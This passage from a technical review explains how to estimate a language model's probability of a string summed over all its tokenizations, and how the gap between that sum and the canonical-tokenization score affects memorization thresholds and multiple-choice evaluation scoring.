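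The method also doesn't carry over directly to models with BPE tokenizers, which have no probabilities to draw from. Chirkova and colleagues used the language model itself to build a proposal that works with any tokenizer. They split the text into blocks, roughly one per word. Working from left to right, they list each block's possible tokenizations, score every one with the model given the tokens chosen so far, rescale the scores to add up to 1, and draw one. Q(T) is the product of the rescaled scores of the tokenizations drawn. If the whole text is one block, this is the ideal proposal, but it requires computing the full sum. With several blocks it is less than ideal, because each block's tokenization is chosen without considering how well the model will predict the next block.

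Estimating the sum requires many model evaluations. Chirkova and colleagues considered up to 128 tokenizations per block, favoring those with the fewest tokens, and drew 30 tokenizations of each 800-token text. Processing at most 100 of these texts took 24 to 48 GPU hours for the smallest GPT-2 and 72 to 120 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The limit of 128 had little effect, since 99.95% of the draws came from the first ten candidates.

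Geh and colleagues used the third proposal, one-step look-ahead. The model generates a tokenization token by token, and at each step the software blocks every token that doesn't match the next characters of the string, then rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. For the string "cab", the first token must be cab, c or ca. Their probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05 rescale to 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. After c, the tokens ab (0.3) and a (0.2) rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. After ca or c+a, only b is left.

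This needs far fewer evaluations than scoring every candidate for every block, but it chooses each token without regard to how likely the rest of the string is to follow. It begins with c 13% of the time, but the two tokenizations that begin with c make up only 6% of the marginal because the model is unlikely to continue from c with the right letters. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* compared how the restricted and the unrestricted model rank the tokenizations of a string and found only a moderate rank correlation, between 0.58 and 0.80.

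The table gives each proposal's probability of drawing a tokenization of "cab", with the resulting weight in parentheses.

| Tokenization | Model's probability | Unigram tokenizer | Block by block | One-step look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.60 | 0.852 (0.70) | 0.909 (0.66) | 0.800 (0.75) |
| ca+b | 0.02 | 0.028 (0.70) | 0.030 (0.66) | 0.067 (0.30) |
| c+ab | 0.03 | 0.114 (0.26) | 0.045 (0.66) | 0.080 (0.38) |
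| c+a+b | 0.01 | 0.006 (1.76) | 0.015 (0.66) | 0.053 (0.19) |

In every column the weights average 0.66 over many draws. The block-by-block proposal is perfect here only because "cab" is a single block.

### Why the estimates come out too low

Evaluators report log-likelihoods, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. An estimate that is half the true value lowers the logarithm by one bit, while one that is one and a half times the true value raises it by only 0.58 bits, so errors that cancel in the probability don't cancel in the logarithm. With a single look-ahead draw for "cab", the log of the estimate averages −0.69 bits, although the true log-likelihood is −0.60. Averaging the weights of many draws before taking the logarithm reduces the bias, and so does using a better proposal.

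On long texts the problem is far worse, because a few tokenizations hold most of the probability and a sampler can miss them all. Suppose the proposal picks the canonical split of each word 98% of the time. For a 500-word document, it will pick the canonical split of every word only about once in 24,000 draws. Nearly every sample contains several non-canonical splits to which the model assigns very low probability. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because very rare samples have enormous weights.

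Such a failure is sometimes visible in the results, because the canonical probability is one term of the marginal. The marginal perplexity therefore can't be higher than the canonical perplexity of the same text, measured in the same unit. On German web text, Cao and Rimell's model had a canonical perplexity of 194.02 per word. Their basic sampler, which drew 128 tokenizations of each document and kept each word's split consistent, put the marginal perplexity at 206.89. The difference is 0.09 bits per word, or 46 bits for a 500-word document, which would make the estimated sum some 70 trillion times smaller than one of its own terms. The basic sampler gave this impossible result on eight of their nine datasets.

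One fix is to include the canonical tokenization every time and sample only the rest. For "cab", that means using the known 0.60 and estimating the remaining 0.06. Cao and Rimell combined this with sampling without replacement, so no tokenization came up twice, and the German figure fell to 192.84. Adding up the probabilities of the 128 tokenizations that the tokenizer ranked highest gave 192.21. They looked more closely at English scientific abstracts and found that about five of the 128 tokenizations supplied most of the total.

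Chirkova and colleagues had the same problem for a different reason. Their software cuts very long words into smaller blocks, and a cut in the middle of a canonical token makes the canonical tokenization impossible to sample. With a maximum block length of 17 characters, this happened to fewer than one in a thousand blocks of French text, but the estimated marginal was still no better than the canonical score for 23% of the sequences. With a maximum of 19, it never happened, and the estimate was better for every sequence. They also checked their method on seven strings short enough to sum the probabilities of all their tokenizations exactly. For "runspiration from quotes", the canonical score was off by 0.036 bits per character and the estimate by 0.0005.

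Exceeding the canonical probability is a weak test of an estimate, because the estimate can still be far below the true sum. One way to check for this is to compare the estimate with a guaranteed lower bound on the sum.

### Scoring without generating

The probabilities of any set of different tokenizations add up to a lower bound on the full sum, since probabilities can't be negative. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* uses this bound. Scoring text is faster than generating it, because a model has to run 100 times in a row to generate 100 tokens but can score 100 existing tokens in one run. The method therefore picks the tokenizations without the model and uses the model only to score them.

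The method begins with the tokenizations that differ from the canonical one by a single split, because these turned out to hold much of the non-canonical probability. For "cab", these are ca+b and c+ab, which together with the canonical tokenization account for 0.65 of the string's total probability of 0.66. A token of 16 characters can be split in at most 15 places, so the list is short even for a long text.

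The method draws the rest of the sample at random from the lattice. The software numbers the paths, draws a number, and uses the path counts at each point to find the matching path. From the start of "cab", two paths go through c, one goes through ca, and one goes straight to the end, so number 3 is ca+b. Different numbers always give different tokenizations. Most paths in a lattice consist of many very short tokens, and models assign these paths low probability, so the method also limits the number of tokens.

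Drawing 10,000 tokenizations of a 300-letter sentence took less than a second on an ordinary processor. In question-answering tests with Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models, the whole procedure was 1.4 to 36.5 times as fast as look-ahead importance sampling with the same number of samples, with the largest speedup on the largest model.

The accuracy comparison covered only the non-canonical part of the sum. Importance sampling gave a lower figure than the decoding-free method in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The decoding-free method can't overestimate, so importance sampling must have been too low in all of those cases. It is unknown how far the decoding-free figure itself falls short, because most tokenizations of a long text remain unscored.

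A sum over only some of the tokenizations gives only a lower bound on the probability that a model will write out a password. A developer making a safety claim would want to show an upper bound.

### Converting the model to characters

In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) instead organize the sum by character. For each character in the string, they calculate the probability that the model's output begins with the string up to that point. Dividing this probability by the previous one gives the probability of that character given the ones before it, which turns a model of tokens into a model of characters.

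The last token may run past the end of the string, so this calculation has to include more than the tokenizations of the string itself. Output beginning with "ca" may start with the tokens ca, cab, c+a or c+ab. Vieira and colleagues call this set the covering of the string. In the example, its members have probabilities of 0.05, 0.60, 0.02 and 0.03, which add up to 0.70. Output beginning with "cab" has a probability of 0.66, so the probability that b follows "ca" is 0.66 / 0.70, or 94%. Given the token ca, however, the model would assign b a probability of 40%. This discrepancy causes trouble whenever a prompt stops in the middle of a token.

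Coverings are large. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the string "Hello, worl" has a covering of 36,608 token sequences, though the one ending in the single token for " world" has 98% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues therefore use beam search. They group sequences that share all their tokens except an unfinished last one, and keep only the K most probable groups at each step. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text.

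Vieira and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set. Keeping more than about eight groups brought little improvement. For the smallest model, the average bits per byte varied by less than 0.001 between K = 2 and K = 128, while the speed fell from 115 bytes per second to 5. They measured accuracy against the method's own result at K = 128 because computing the exact answer was infeasible. They expect models trained on randomly varied tokenizations to need a much larger K, since those models spread their probability over more candidates.

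Unlike a plain partial sum, pruning can also make the result too high. Suppose the search keeps only one group for "cab". The first letter, c, correctly gets a probability of 0.75. The search then drops the token c and keeps ca and cab, which are both unfinished. Both continue with a, so a gets a probability of 1. The next step drops ca, so b also gets a probability of 1. The product is 0.75, but the true probability is 0.66. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) uses an approximation with this kind of error to save computation when training a smaller byte-level model on a large model's predictions. Its probabilities are exact for the first byte of each token and approximate for the others.

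One group of faster methods leaves out all non-canonical sequences. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, use the fact that BPE can determine all but the last few tokens of an unfinished text without knowing what comes next, so only the end of the text has several possible tokenizations. For random 100-character passages, the model had to process 24.2 tokens on average with their method, compared with 23.5 for ordinary scoring and about 2 × 10³⁰ for the full covering.

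*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) proves the formula behind such methods, again a sum over a covering. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) extends the formula so that a model with a larger vocabulary can score text cut into the tokens of a smaller one. Hayase and colleagues use "exact" to mean exact apart from any probability on non-canonical sequences. Their method handles prompts that stop partway through a token, but it leaves out those sequences and so doesn't give the marginal probability.

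### What access the methods need

To score a tokenization such as ca+b, an evaluator must be able to submit those two tokens and see the probability of each. The unigram proposal, the block-by-block proposal and the decoding-free method need only this access. Look-ahead sampling and character-level search also need the probabilities of all possible next tokens at every step. Anyone with a copy of an open model can get all these probabilities, which is why *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies* used only open models.

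Commercial interfaces often don't provide the access needed for this estimate. If an interface accepts only text, its tokenizer will always turn "cab" into the canonical token, so the evaluator can't test other tokenizations. If it doesn't return token probabilities, the evaluator can't compute the sum. Returning only the few most probable tokens helps little, since non-canonical tokens usually rank far lower.

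The remaining option is to run the model repeatedly and count how often the string appears. Counting automatically includes every tokenization, because the evaluator sees only the text. But if a string has a probability of one in a million, the evaluator needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The method is hopeless for a whole paragraph, and only the developer can make that estimate.

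### Models that read bytes

The sum is unnecessary if a string has only one tokenization. Every string has only one if the model's vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes. For example, "cab" can only be c+a+b. The canonical and marginal probabilities are then equal, so the marginal gap is zero for every text.

Byte-level models used to lag behind models with larger tokens. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted existing models into byte-level ones with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which stayed competitive with ordinary models on standard benchmarks. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) goes further, removing everything except the 256 bytes from the vocabulary of a 27-billion-parameter model.

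Bolmo still pools bytes into larger patches for internal processing. The evaluator doesn't need to sum over patch boundaries as long as the text alone determines them. If a model sampled the boundaries at random during generation, the same text could be produced with different boundaries, and the evaluator would have to sum over those instead of over tokenizations.

Converting a model to bytes also doesn't give the original model's marginal probabilities. The byte-level version has an exact score for every string, but the conversion involves further training, which, as Hayase and colleagues note, inevitably changes the model's output distribution to some extent.

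## How large the gap is and when it can change a verdict

The marginal gap is zero for a model that reads single bytes. For models with larger tokens it has to be measured, and its size depends on the text, the language and the model. On ordinary English prose, the gap is usually under 1% of the log-likelihood. Over a long text, even that can be a large factor in probability, because the log-likelihood is many bits and each bit is a factor of two.

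### Measurements on ordinary text

The early measurements used models that are small and old by today's standards. For *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell trained two 18-layer models, one English and one German, on news articles published up to September 2017, using the 2019 Transformer-XL design. They scored 500 documents from each of several sources (200 for German web text), using 128 tokenizations of each document, and reported perplexity per word. On English news from the same collection as the training data, switching to the marginal likelihood lowered perplexity by 0.3%, from 22.62 to 22.56. Perplexity fell by 0.8% on Wikipedia and by 1.9% on arXiv abstracts (from 179.20 to 175.87).

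Chirkova and colleagues measured the gap for the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 126 million parameters, and for a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022. They used up to 100 passages of 800 tokens from each source, though only 63 for news and 12 for C++ code. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Text | Canonical score (bits per character) | Gap (bits per character) | Gap as a share of the score |
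|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | News | 0.9421 | 0.0028 | 0.30% |
| GPT-2 | Wikipedia | 1.1076 | 0.0050 | 0.45% |
| GPT-2 | Tweets | 1.9610 | 0.0307 | 1.56% |
| GPT-2 | Transcribed speech | 1.0234 | 0.0204 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM | Transcribed speech | 0.9022 | 0.0020 | 0.23% |
| BLOOM | Tweets | 1.7889 | 0.0236 | 1.32% |
| BLOOM | French | 0.8001 | 0.0008 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM | Urdu | 0.8785 | 0.0088 | 1.00% |
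| BLOOM | Basque | 1.2432 | 0.0163 | 1.31% |
| BLOOM | C++ code | 0.6053 | 0.0059 | 0.98% |

Most gaps were below 0.5% of the score. The larger ones came from languages scarce in the training data, such as Basque and Urdu, and from text unlike the training data, such as tweets. The gap also depends on the model, so a figure for a text means little without the model's name. On transcripts of White House speeches, GPT-2's gap was ten times BLOOM's.

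Cao and Rimell's 1.9% for scientific abstracts is a reduction in perplexity, while Chirkova and colleagues' 1.99% for transcribed speech is a reduction in bits, so the two can't be compared directly. The perplexity on the abstracts falls from 179.20 to 175.87 per word, or from 7.485 to 7.458 bits per word. That gap is 0.027 bits per word, 0.36% of the total. Assuming five or six characters per word, GPT-2's gap on transcribed speech is about four times as large in bits per word.

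Percentages can also mislead when the scores are all in the same unit. In bits per character, GPT-2's gap is larger on tweets than on speeches, but it is a smaller percentage of the score on tweets because tweets are much harder for GPT-2 to predict, which makes the total score higher.

Geh and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model on short English strings from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The estimated marginal probability was never meaningfully higher than the canonical one.

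More recent studies cover newer models but mostly don't measure the gap directly. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) included Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and again found most of the probability on the canonical tokenization. It compared ways of estimating the marginal and the accuracy of the resulting answers, rather than the size of the gap. The sampling method that Geh and colleagues used often underestimates the non-canonical part, so the true gap on the science questions may be somewhat larger than they measured. Other studies from 2025 counted how often models write non-canonical text, which gives indirect evidence about the gap.

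### Rare words carry most of the gap

The gap is very uneven across a text. Chirkova and colleagues ran their block-by-block sampler on GPT-2 and recorded how likely it was to choose the canonical tokenization of each word in a set of Wikipedia articles. These probabilities approximate each word's canonical share.

| Canonical share | Proportion of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Above 99.9% | 90% | larger, amphibians, resemble |
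| 99% to 99.9% | 6.1% | crocodiles, sailed, precursors |
| 90% to 99% | 2.2% | warships, redemption, Metoposaurus |
| 50% to 90% | 0.7% | ironclad, Peltobatrachus |
| Below 50% | 0.7% | temnospondyls, semiaquatic |

A word with a canonical share of 99.9% has a gap of 0.0014 bits, and one with a share of 50% has a gap of 1 bit. Averaged over all words, the first two rows, which cover the most predictable 96% of words, therefore contribute at most about 0.002 bits per word to the gap. The last row covers fewer than 1% of words but contributes at least 0.007 bits per word, at least three times as much.

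Rare words have larger gaps for two reasons. The tokenizer has no single token for them, so their canonical tokenization has several pieces, and there are more plausible alternative splits. The canonical sequence also appears rarely in the training data, so the model has learned only a weak preference for it. In tweets, GPT-2 split 7.5% of the rarer words non-canonically, compared with 2.2% of the more common ones. About 40% of the rarer words were split into three or more tokens, compared with 3% of the common ones.

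The same pattern appears in the short strings for which Chirkova and colleagues computed the exact total probability over all tokenizations. The gap is about 0.0002 bits for "It's Friday today", 0.5 bits for "Did organgatuangs fly", and 0.86 bits for "runspiration from quotes", where the canonical tokenization has only 55% of the string's probability.

Sometimes the canonical tokenization isn't the most probable one. Geh and colleagues give the example of "tongueless", which Gemma's tokenizer splits into tong+uel+ess. That tokenization has 47.4% of the string's probability, while tongue+less, which follows the structure of the word, has 51.8%. The canonical score is therefore 1.08 bits below the string's log-probability, which makes the word look about half as probable as it is.

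Their more extreme example is the invented word "Hypnopaturist". Its canonical tokenization, Hyp+nop+atu+rist, has 0.04% of the string's probability, while Hyp+no+patu+rist has 99.48%. The canonical score is therefore too low by a factor of 2,500, or about 11 bits.

These two words also show the limits of the previous section's shortcut of scoring only the tokenizations that split one canonical token in two. It misses Tongue+less, which has fewer tokens than the canonical tokenization, and Hyp+no+patu+rist, which has the same number but puts a boundary in a different place. A random draw could still find either one if the string is a single word, but it is much less likely to if the word is in a long document.

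Odd formatting can have the same effect as odd words. Vieira and colleagues examined the opening of a Wikipedia article about the actor Robert Boulter, which uses ordinary words but comes from a collection that puts spaces around punctuation and writes the hyphen in "guest-starring" as "@-@". Under GPT-2, the canonical tokenization had only 2.7% of the passage's probability, a gap of 5.2 bits, which is far above the average for a passage of that length. It ranked fourth among the tokenizations they found, and the leading ones differed mainly in how they split line breaks and the spaces near punctuation. An evaluator who scores text scraped from web pages or extracted from PDFs could run into similar cases.

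### From bits per character to whole passages

Memorization tests and many other evaluations are about whole passages, so the gap per character has to be multiplied by the passage's length:

marginal probability / canonical probability = 2^(gap per character × number of characters)

For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, a gap of 0.0050 bits per character adds up to 1 bit over 200 characters, so the marginal probability is twice the canonical one. On tweets, the gap is 0.0307 bits per character, or about 6 bits over the same length, which is a factor of about 70. The table applies the same formula to three lengths.

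| Model and text | 30 characters | 200 characters | 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, French | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1.1 | 2 | 32 |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.4 | 10 | 81,000 |
| GPT-2, transcribed speech | 1.5 | 17 | 1.4 million |
| GPT-2, tweets | 1.9 | 71 | 1.7 billion |

Text length can explain why Geh and colleagues found no meaningful gap while others measured a steady one. An answer to a science question is a few words of plain English. At GPT-2's rate for Wikipedia, a 30-character answer would have a gap of 0.15 bits, which is easily lost in the error of a sampling estimate. With the same gap per character, a long article would have a much larger total gap.

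A gap of 1 bit is a factor of two in probability, but it is only 0.45% of GPT-2's canonical score for 200 characters of Wikipedia, which is about 221 bits. Someone comparing language models by their average score can usually ignore a gap that small, but it matters to someone estimating whether a model would write the passage once or twice in a million runs.

The factors in the table come from averages, but the gap varies widely between passages. A 200-character passage of Wikipedia contains about 36 words, at about 5.5 characters per word. If the words with a canonical share below 50% were scattered at random, about 22% of such passages would contain at least one. These words cluster, however, because an article that mentions temnospondyls once tends to mention them again. Most passages therefore have a gap well below 1 bit, and a few have a much larger one.

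Repeated words also complicate the sum, because models tend to split a word the same way each time. Chatzi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate longer Wikipedia texts into German and looked for words that it split non-canonically. In 88% of cases, it split every later occurrence of the word in the same non-canonical way. Cao and Rimell measured the strength of this preference on scientific abstracts. The average loss for a repeated word was 3.97 when its tokenization matched an earlier one and 14.93 when the tokenization was new. The difference corresponds to a factor of more than 50,000 in probability.

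A repeated word therefore adds to the gap mainly the first time. Suppose the canonical tokenization of a name has a 60% share at the first occurrence, and the model then repeats whichever split it used. After ten occurrences, the canonical share is still about 60%. If each split were independent of the earlier ones, the share would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Multiplying one word's gap by the number of times it appears can therefore greatly exaggerate the total. The averages in the table avoid this error because Chirkova and colleagues measured them on whole passages.

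The more serious limitation is that all these averages come from ordinary text that the models had not memorized. Chirkova and colleagues avoided anything the models had trained on. They tested GPT-2 on Wikipedia because its developers had left Wikipedia out of the training data, and for news and speeches they used only material released after BLOOM's training had begun. It would therefore be a mistake to apply their figures to a passage that a model has memorized.

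There is some reason to expect smaller gaps on memorized text. A probability can't exceed 1, so the marginal gap can't be larger than the negative log₂ of the canonical probability. If a model gives the canonical tokens of a passage a probability of one half, the gap is at most 1 bit, however long the passage is. Cao and Rimell's English model had a gap of 0.002 bits per word on news articles from its training data and 0.004 on unseen ones. Their German model showed no such difference, though, and most articles in a training set are not memorized.

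However, the memorized strings that worry developers most are often passwords, email addresses, unusual names and lines of code, which are rare and can plausibly be split into tokens in many ways. When a model has only weakly memorized such a string, the string's canonical probability is low and the upper limit on the gap is of little help.

### How often models write non-canonical text

Geh and colleagues also sampled text from their models without a prompt and found that the percentage of canonical outputs fell as the outputs grew longer. Length and content both help explain the apparent conflict with their finding that the canonical probability is nearly equal to the marginal. Most of the non-canonical outputs were not in English, and many consisted of code or of languages that use characters outside the basic Latin alphabet, whereas the science questions contained no such text.

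Chatzi and colleagues proved that, with BPE and two other common tokenizers, a sequence that has become non-canonical stays non-canonical whatever token comes next. This helps explain the effect of length. For example, if a model has a 0.1% chance of a non-canonical split at each word, about 90% of its 100-word outputs will be canonical, but only 37% of its 1,000-word outputs will be.

The share of canonical outputs, or canonicality rate, is directly related to the marginal gap. It is the average canonical share of the strings that the model writes, weighted by how often it writes them:

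canonicality rate = sum over strings of (marginal probability × canonical share)

For the six-token model, this average is the 0.80 found earlier. By Jensen's inequality, the average gap over a model's own outputs is at least −log₂ of this rate. Counting non-canonical outputs therefore gives a lower bound on the average gap without summing over tokenizations.

Vieira and colleagues estimated canonicality rates for text generated without a prompt. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was about 38%, so its average gap was therefore 1.4 bits or more. The corresponding minimums were 1.5 bits for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.8 bits for the 3-billion one, with no clear trend by model size. For the Llama models, the rate stopped falling after about 256 tokens, presumably because few of their outputs ran much longer. For GPT-2, which tends to ramble, the rate was still falling at 1,024 tokens,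 where Vieira and colleagues cut the outputs off.

When the models are given a prompt and a short task, most outputs are canonical, but the rate varies greatly by language. The table shows the percentage of non-canonical outputs from the two open models that Chatzi and colleagues tested. The source texts were 30 to 300 characters long, and the outputs were generated from the models' unaltered probabilities.

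| Task | Output language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | English | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Rephrasing | German | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| Rephrasing | Turkish | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Spell checking | English | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Translation | German | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Translation | Swahili | 18.6% | 37.2% |
| Translation | Turkish | 27.6% | 44.4% |

For rephrased English, the canonical score captures nearly all of the string's probability. For Qwen's Turkish translations, the canonical share averages 55.6%, so the average gap is at least 0.85 bits, even though the texts are only a few sentences long. The rise for English spell checking probably comes from the typos the researchers added to the input. Misspelled words are rare strings, so a model that copies one or only partly corrects it has no familiar way to split it into tokens.

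Evidence on commercial models is more limited, because several providers reveal only the number of tokens in an output, and some non-canonical splits can't be detected from that number. Measured this way, fewer than 1% of outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were non-canonical. The commercial models in the study were mostly small and inexpensive, and developers have since released several generations of larger models. A safety evaluator who needs the figure for a current model in a particular language would have to measure it.

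### When a threshold gives a different answer

Many evaluations end in a yes-or-no verdict. A developer might call a secret safe if the model's probability of writing it is below one in a million. Replacing the canonical probability with the marginal changes such a verdict only if the threshold lies between the two:

canonical probability < threshold ≤ marginal probability

Using the marginal instead of the canonical probability can change a verdict only from below the threshold to at or above it, since the marginal is never smaller. If the canonical probability reaches the threshold, so does the marginal, and there is no need to calculate it. If the canonical probability falls short, the verdict changes only when the shortfall in bits is no larger than the marginal gap.

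Suppose a model gives a password a canonical probability of one in a billion, about 10 bits below the threshold of one in a million. If the gap is a small fraction of a bit, as it is for an ordinary English phrase, the password stays far below the threshold. If the password instead behaves like "Hypnopaturist", with a canonical share of 0.04%, its marginal probability is one in 400,000, which is above the threshold, so a verdict of "safe" would be wrong.

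When an evaluator tests many strings, the number of verdicts that change depends on how many strings score close to the threshold. Suppose 1,000 passages have canonical log-probabilities spread evenly over a 100-bit range around the threshold, or ten per bit. If every passage has a gap of 1 bit, the ten passages less than 1 bit below the threshold cross it, and 1% of the verdicts change. With a gap of 6 bits, 60 passages cross. If all the scores are far from the threshold, even a large gap changes no verdicts.

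This suggests saving computation by estimating the marginal only for strings that fall slightly short of the threshold. The margin is hard to set because an average gap is a poor guide for a single string, as the passage about Robert Boulter shows, so it should be wide for names, code, unusual formatting and less common languages. A partial sum over tokenizations is only a lower bound on the marginal, so it can prove that a string crosses the threshold but not that it stays below.

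### When a comparison comes out the other way

Other evaluations compare two scores. They may ask which of two answers a model finds more probable, or which of two models predicts a text better. Call the two candidates A and B, and let A's lead be the difference between their log-likelihoods. Then

marginal lead of A = canonical lead of A + (gap of A − gap of B)

Only the difference between the two candidates' gaps can change the verdict. If both have a gap of 10 bits, the lead stays the same. If A is ahead on the canonical score, B overtakes A only when B's gap exceeds A's by more than A's lead.

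Suppose a model's canonical score favors "speechless" over "tongueless" by 0.5 bits as the completion of a sentence. If "speechless" is a single token with almost no gap, adding the 1.08-bit gap for "tongueless" puts "tongueless" ahead by about 0.58 bits. If the canonical lead were 2 bits, "speechless" would stay ahead.

In the measurements by Chirkova and colleagues, BLOOM's canonical score was 0.8785 bits per character on Urdu and 0.8813 on Spanish, so Urdu was ahead by 0.0028. The gaps for the two languages differed by 0.0075, which would have reversed their order if Spanish had had the larger gap. Urdu had the larger gap, so its lead grew. Switching to the marginal did not change the order of the twelve kinds of text they tested with BLOOM or the four they tested with GPT-2.

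Comparisons between models work the same way. On transcribed speech, BLOOM's canonical score was better than GPT-2's by 0.121 bits per character. GPT-2's gap was larger by 0.018, so BLOOM's lead on marginal scores was 0.103, about 15% smaller. BLOOM still wins comfortably, but a model with a gap as small as BLOOM's and a canonical lead of only 0.01 bits per character would have fallen behind GPT-2 on marginal scores.

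A larger test set would not protect against that kind of reversal. It would reduce the random error in an average score, so with enough text even a lead of 0.01 bits per character becomes statistically reliable. But it would not shrink the difference between two models' average gaps, which depends on the models and the kind of text and is not included in the error bars on the canonical scores.

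## Scoring answers in tests of knowledge

In many knowledge tests, the evaluator compares the model's probabilities for several possible answers and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. This avoids having to mark free-form answers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a correct answer can have many wordings, and that the best automatic tools for recognizing them are language models. When a commercial interface doesn't return probabilities, evaluators have to let the model write an answer instead.

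### Letters, full answers and blanks

Evaluators use likelihood to test knowledge in three main ways. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, illustrates the first two with a multiple-choice school science question about whether the Earth's core is mostly made of basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options as A to D and ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. Question sets about hazardous knowledge often use this format. In full-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the words "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz". The developers of GPT-3 introduced this method because their model did much better with it. Full-text scoring can't properly score an option such as "none of the above", which makes no sense without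 the list.

Scoring a model on answer letters can give very different results from scoring it on the full text of the answers. On MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored no better than chance with letters until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although full-text scoring showed some knowledge before then. Strong models score higher with letters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 70B got 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full text. A model also has to learn the letter format separately from the facts. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, found that training a model to write the correct letter did not reliably improve its ranking of the full answers.

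The third method is to stop a sentence before a missing word and measure the probability the model gives that word. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, use the sentence "When driving, it is not safe to drink ___", where "alcohol" is a sensible completion. They warn that the raw probability is hard to interpret because it measures how the model divides its probability among competing words, not whether a word is a valid completion. In a sentence about what a computer is not, a model with 135 million parameters gave "airplane" a probability of 0.55%. By their estimate, about 53 continuations were plausible at that point, so even a true completion could have a low probability. In a sentence about what a computer is, the probability of "airplane" fell to 0.003%. Comparing the two probabilities is more informative than looking at either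 one alone.

### Answers of several tokens

A letter is usually one token, but a full answer may be several. In the standard procedure described by Biderman and colleagues, the evaluator appends the answer's tokens to the prompt's, runs the model once and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Suppose the question is what makes leaves green, and the tokenizer splits "chlorophyll" into chlor+oph+yll. The model gives the first token a probability of 1/32, the second 1/2, and the third almost 1. The answer has a negative log probability of about 5 + 1 + 0 = 6 bits. The table compares it with two wrong answers, using invented numbers. The character counts include the space before each answer.

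| Answer | Tokens | Characters | Bits | Bits per token | Bits per character | Bits without the question | Bits saved by the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.83 | 8 | 3 |
| chlorophyll | 3 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 18 | 12 |
| minerals in the soil | 4 | 21 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.48 | 20 | 10 |

"Water" has the highest raw probability because it has the fewest bits. Each extra token can only lower an answer's probability, so short answers tend to score higher. Evaluators therefore often divide an answer's log-probability by its length, a method called length normalization.

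Dividing by the number of tokens ranks "chlorophyll" first. This rule favors words that the tokenizer splits into predictable pieces, since "yll" raises the token count but adds almost no bits to the total. If "chlorophyll" were a single token with the same total of 6 bits, it would come last and "minerals in the soil" would come first. Like perplexity, scores per token depend on the tokenizer, a weakness that *Beyond Metrics* (2024) also describes. The example shows that even the ranking of answers within one model can depend on the tokenizer, although Gu and colleagues consider this objection irrelevant because the evaluator only ranks answers within one model.

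Dividing by characters or bytes removes that dependence. Here, it makes the wrong answer, "minerals in the soil", win narrowly. The rule treats every character as if it should add the same number of bits, which has odd effects on short answers. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.50 and "yes" 0.45. Counting the leading space, "no" gets 0.33 bits per character and "yes" gets 0.29, so "yes" wins only because it has one more letter. In Gu and colleagues' tests, this accident raised one small model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 56.6% to 61.1%. Characters and bytes give the same ranking for plain English, but dividing by bytes helps answers in scripts that use several bytes per character.

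The last two columns use a different correction. The evaluator also scores each answer after a bare prompt such as "Answer:", without the question, and subtracts:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | "Answer:")

This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the question and the answer. It measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) recommended it because different correct answers compete for probability, even though only one of them is on the list. Gu and colleagues give the example of "whirlpool bath", which is less likely than "bathtub" whatever the question. In the table, "chlorophyll" scores highest because the question raises its log probability by 12 bits.

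As with perplexity, the marginal probability can't be divided by a number of tokens, but it works with the other rules. Switching to the marginal should matter less with PMI, because the marginal gap cancels out in the subtraction if the canonical tokenization has the same share of the answer's probability with and without the question.

Gu and colleagues compared the rules on 15 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on four of their datasets. In HellaSwag, the correct answer is the most natural continuation of a passage, and PIQA's questions are about everyday physical tasks.

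| Dataset | Raw | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 |

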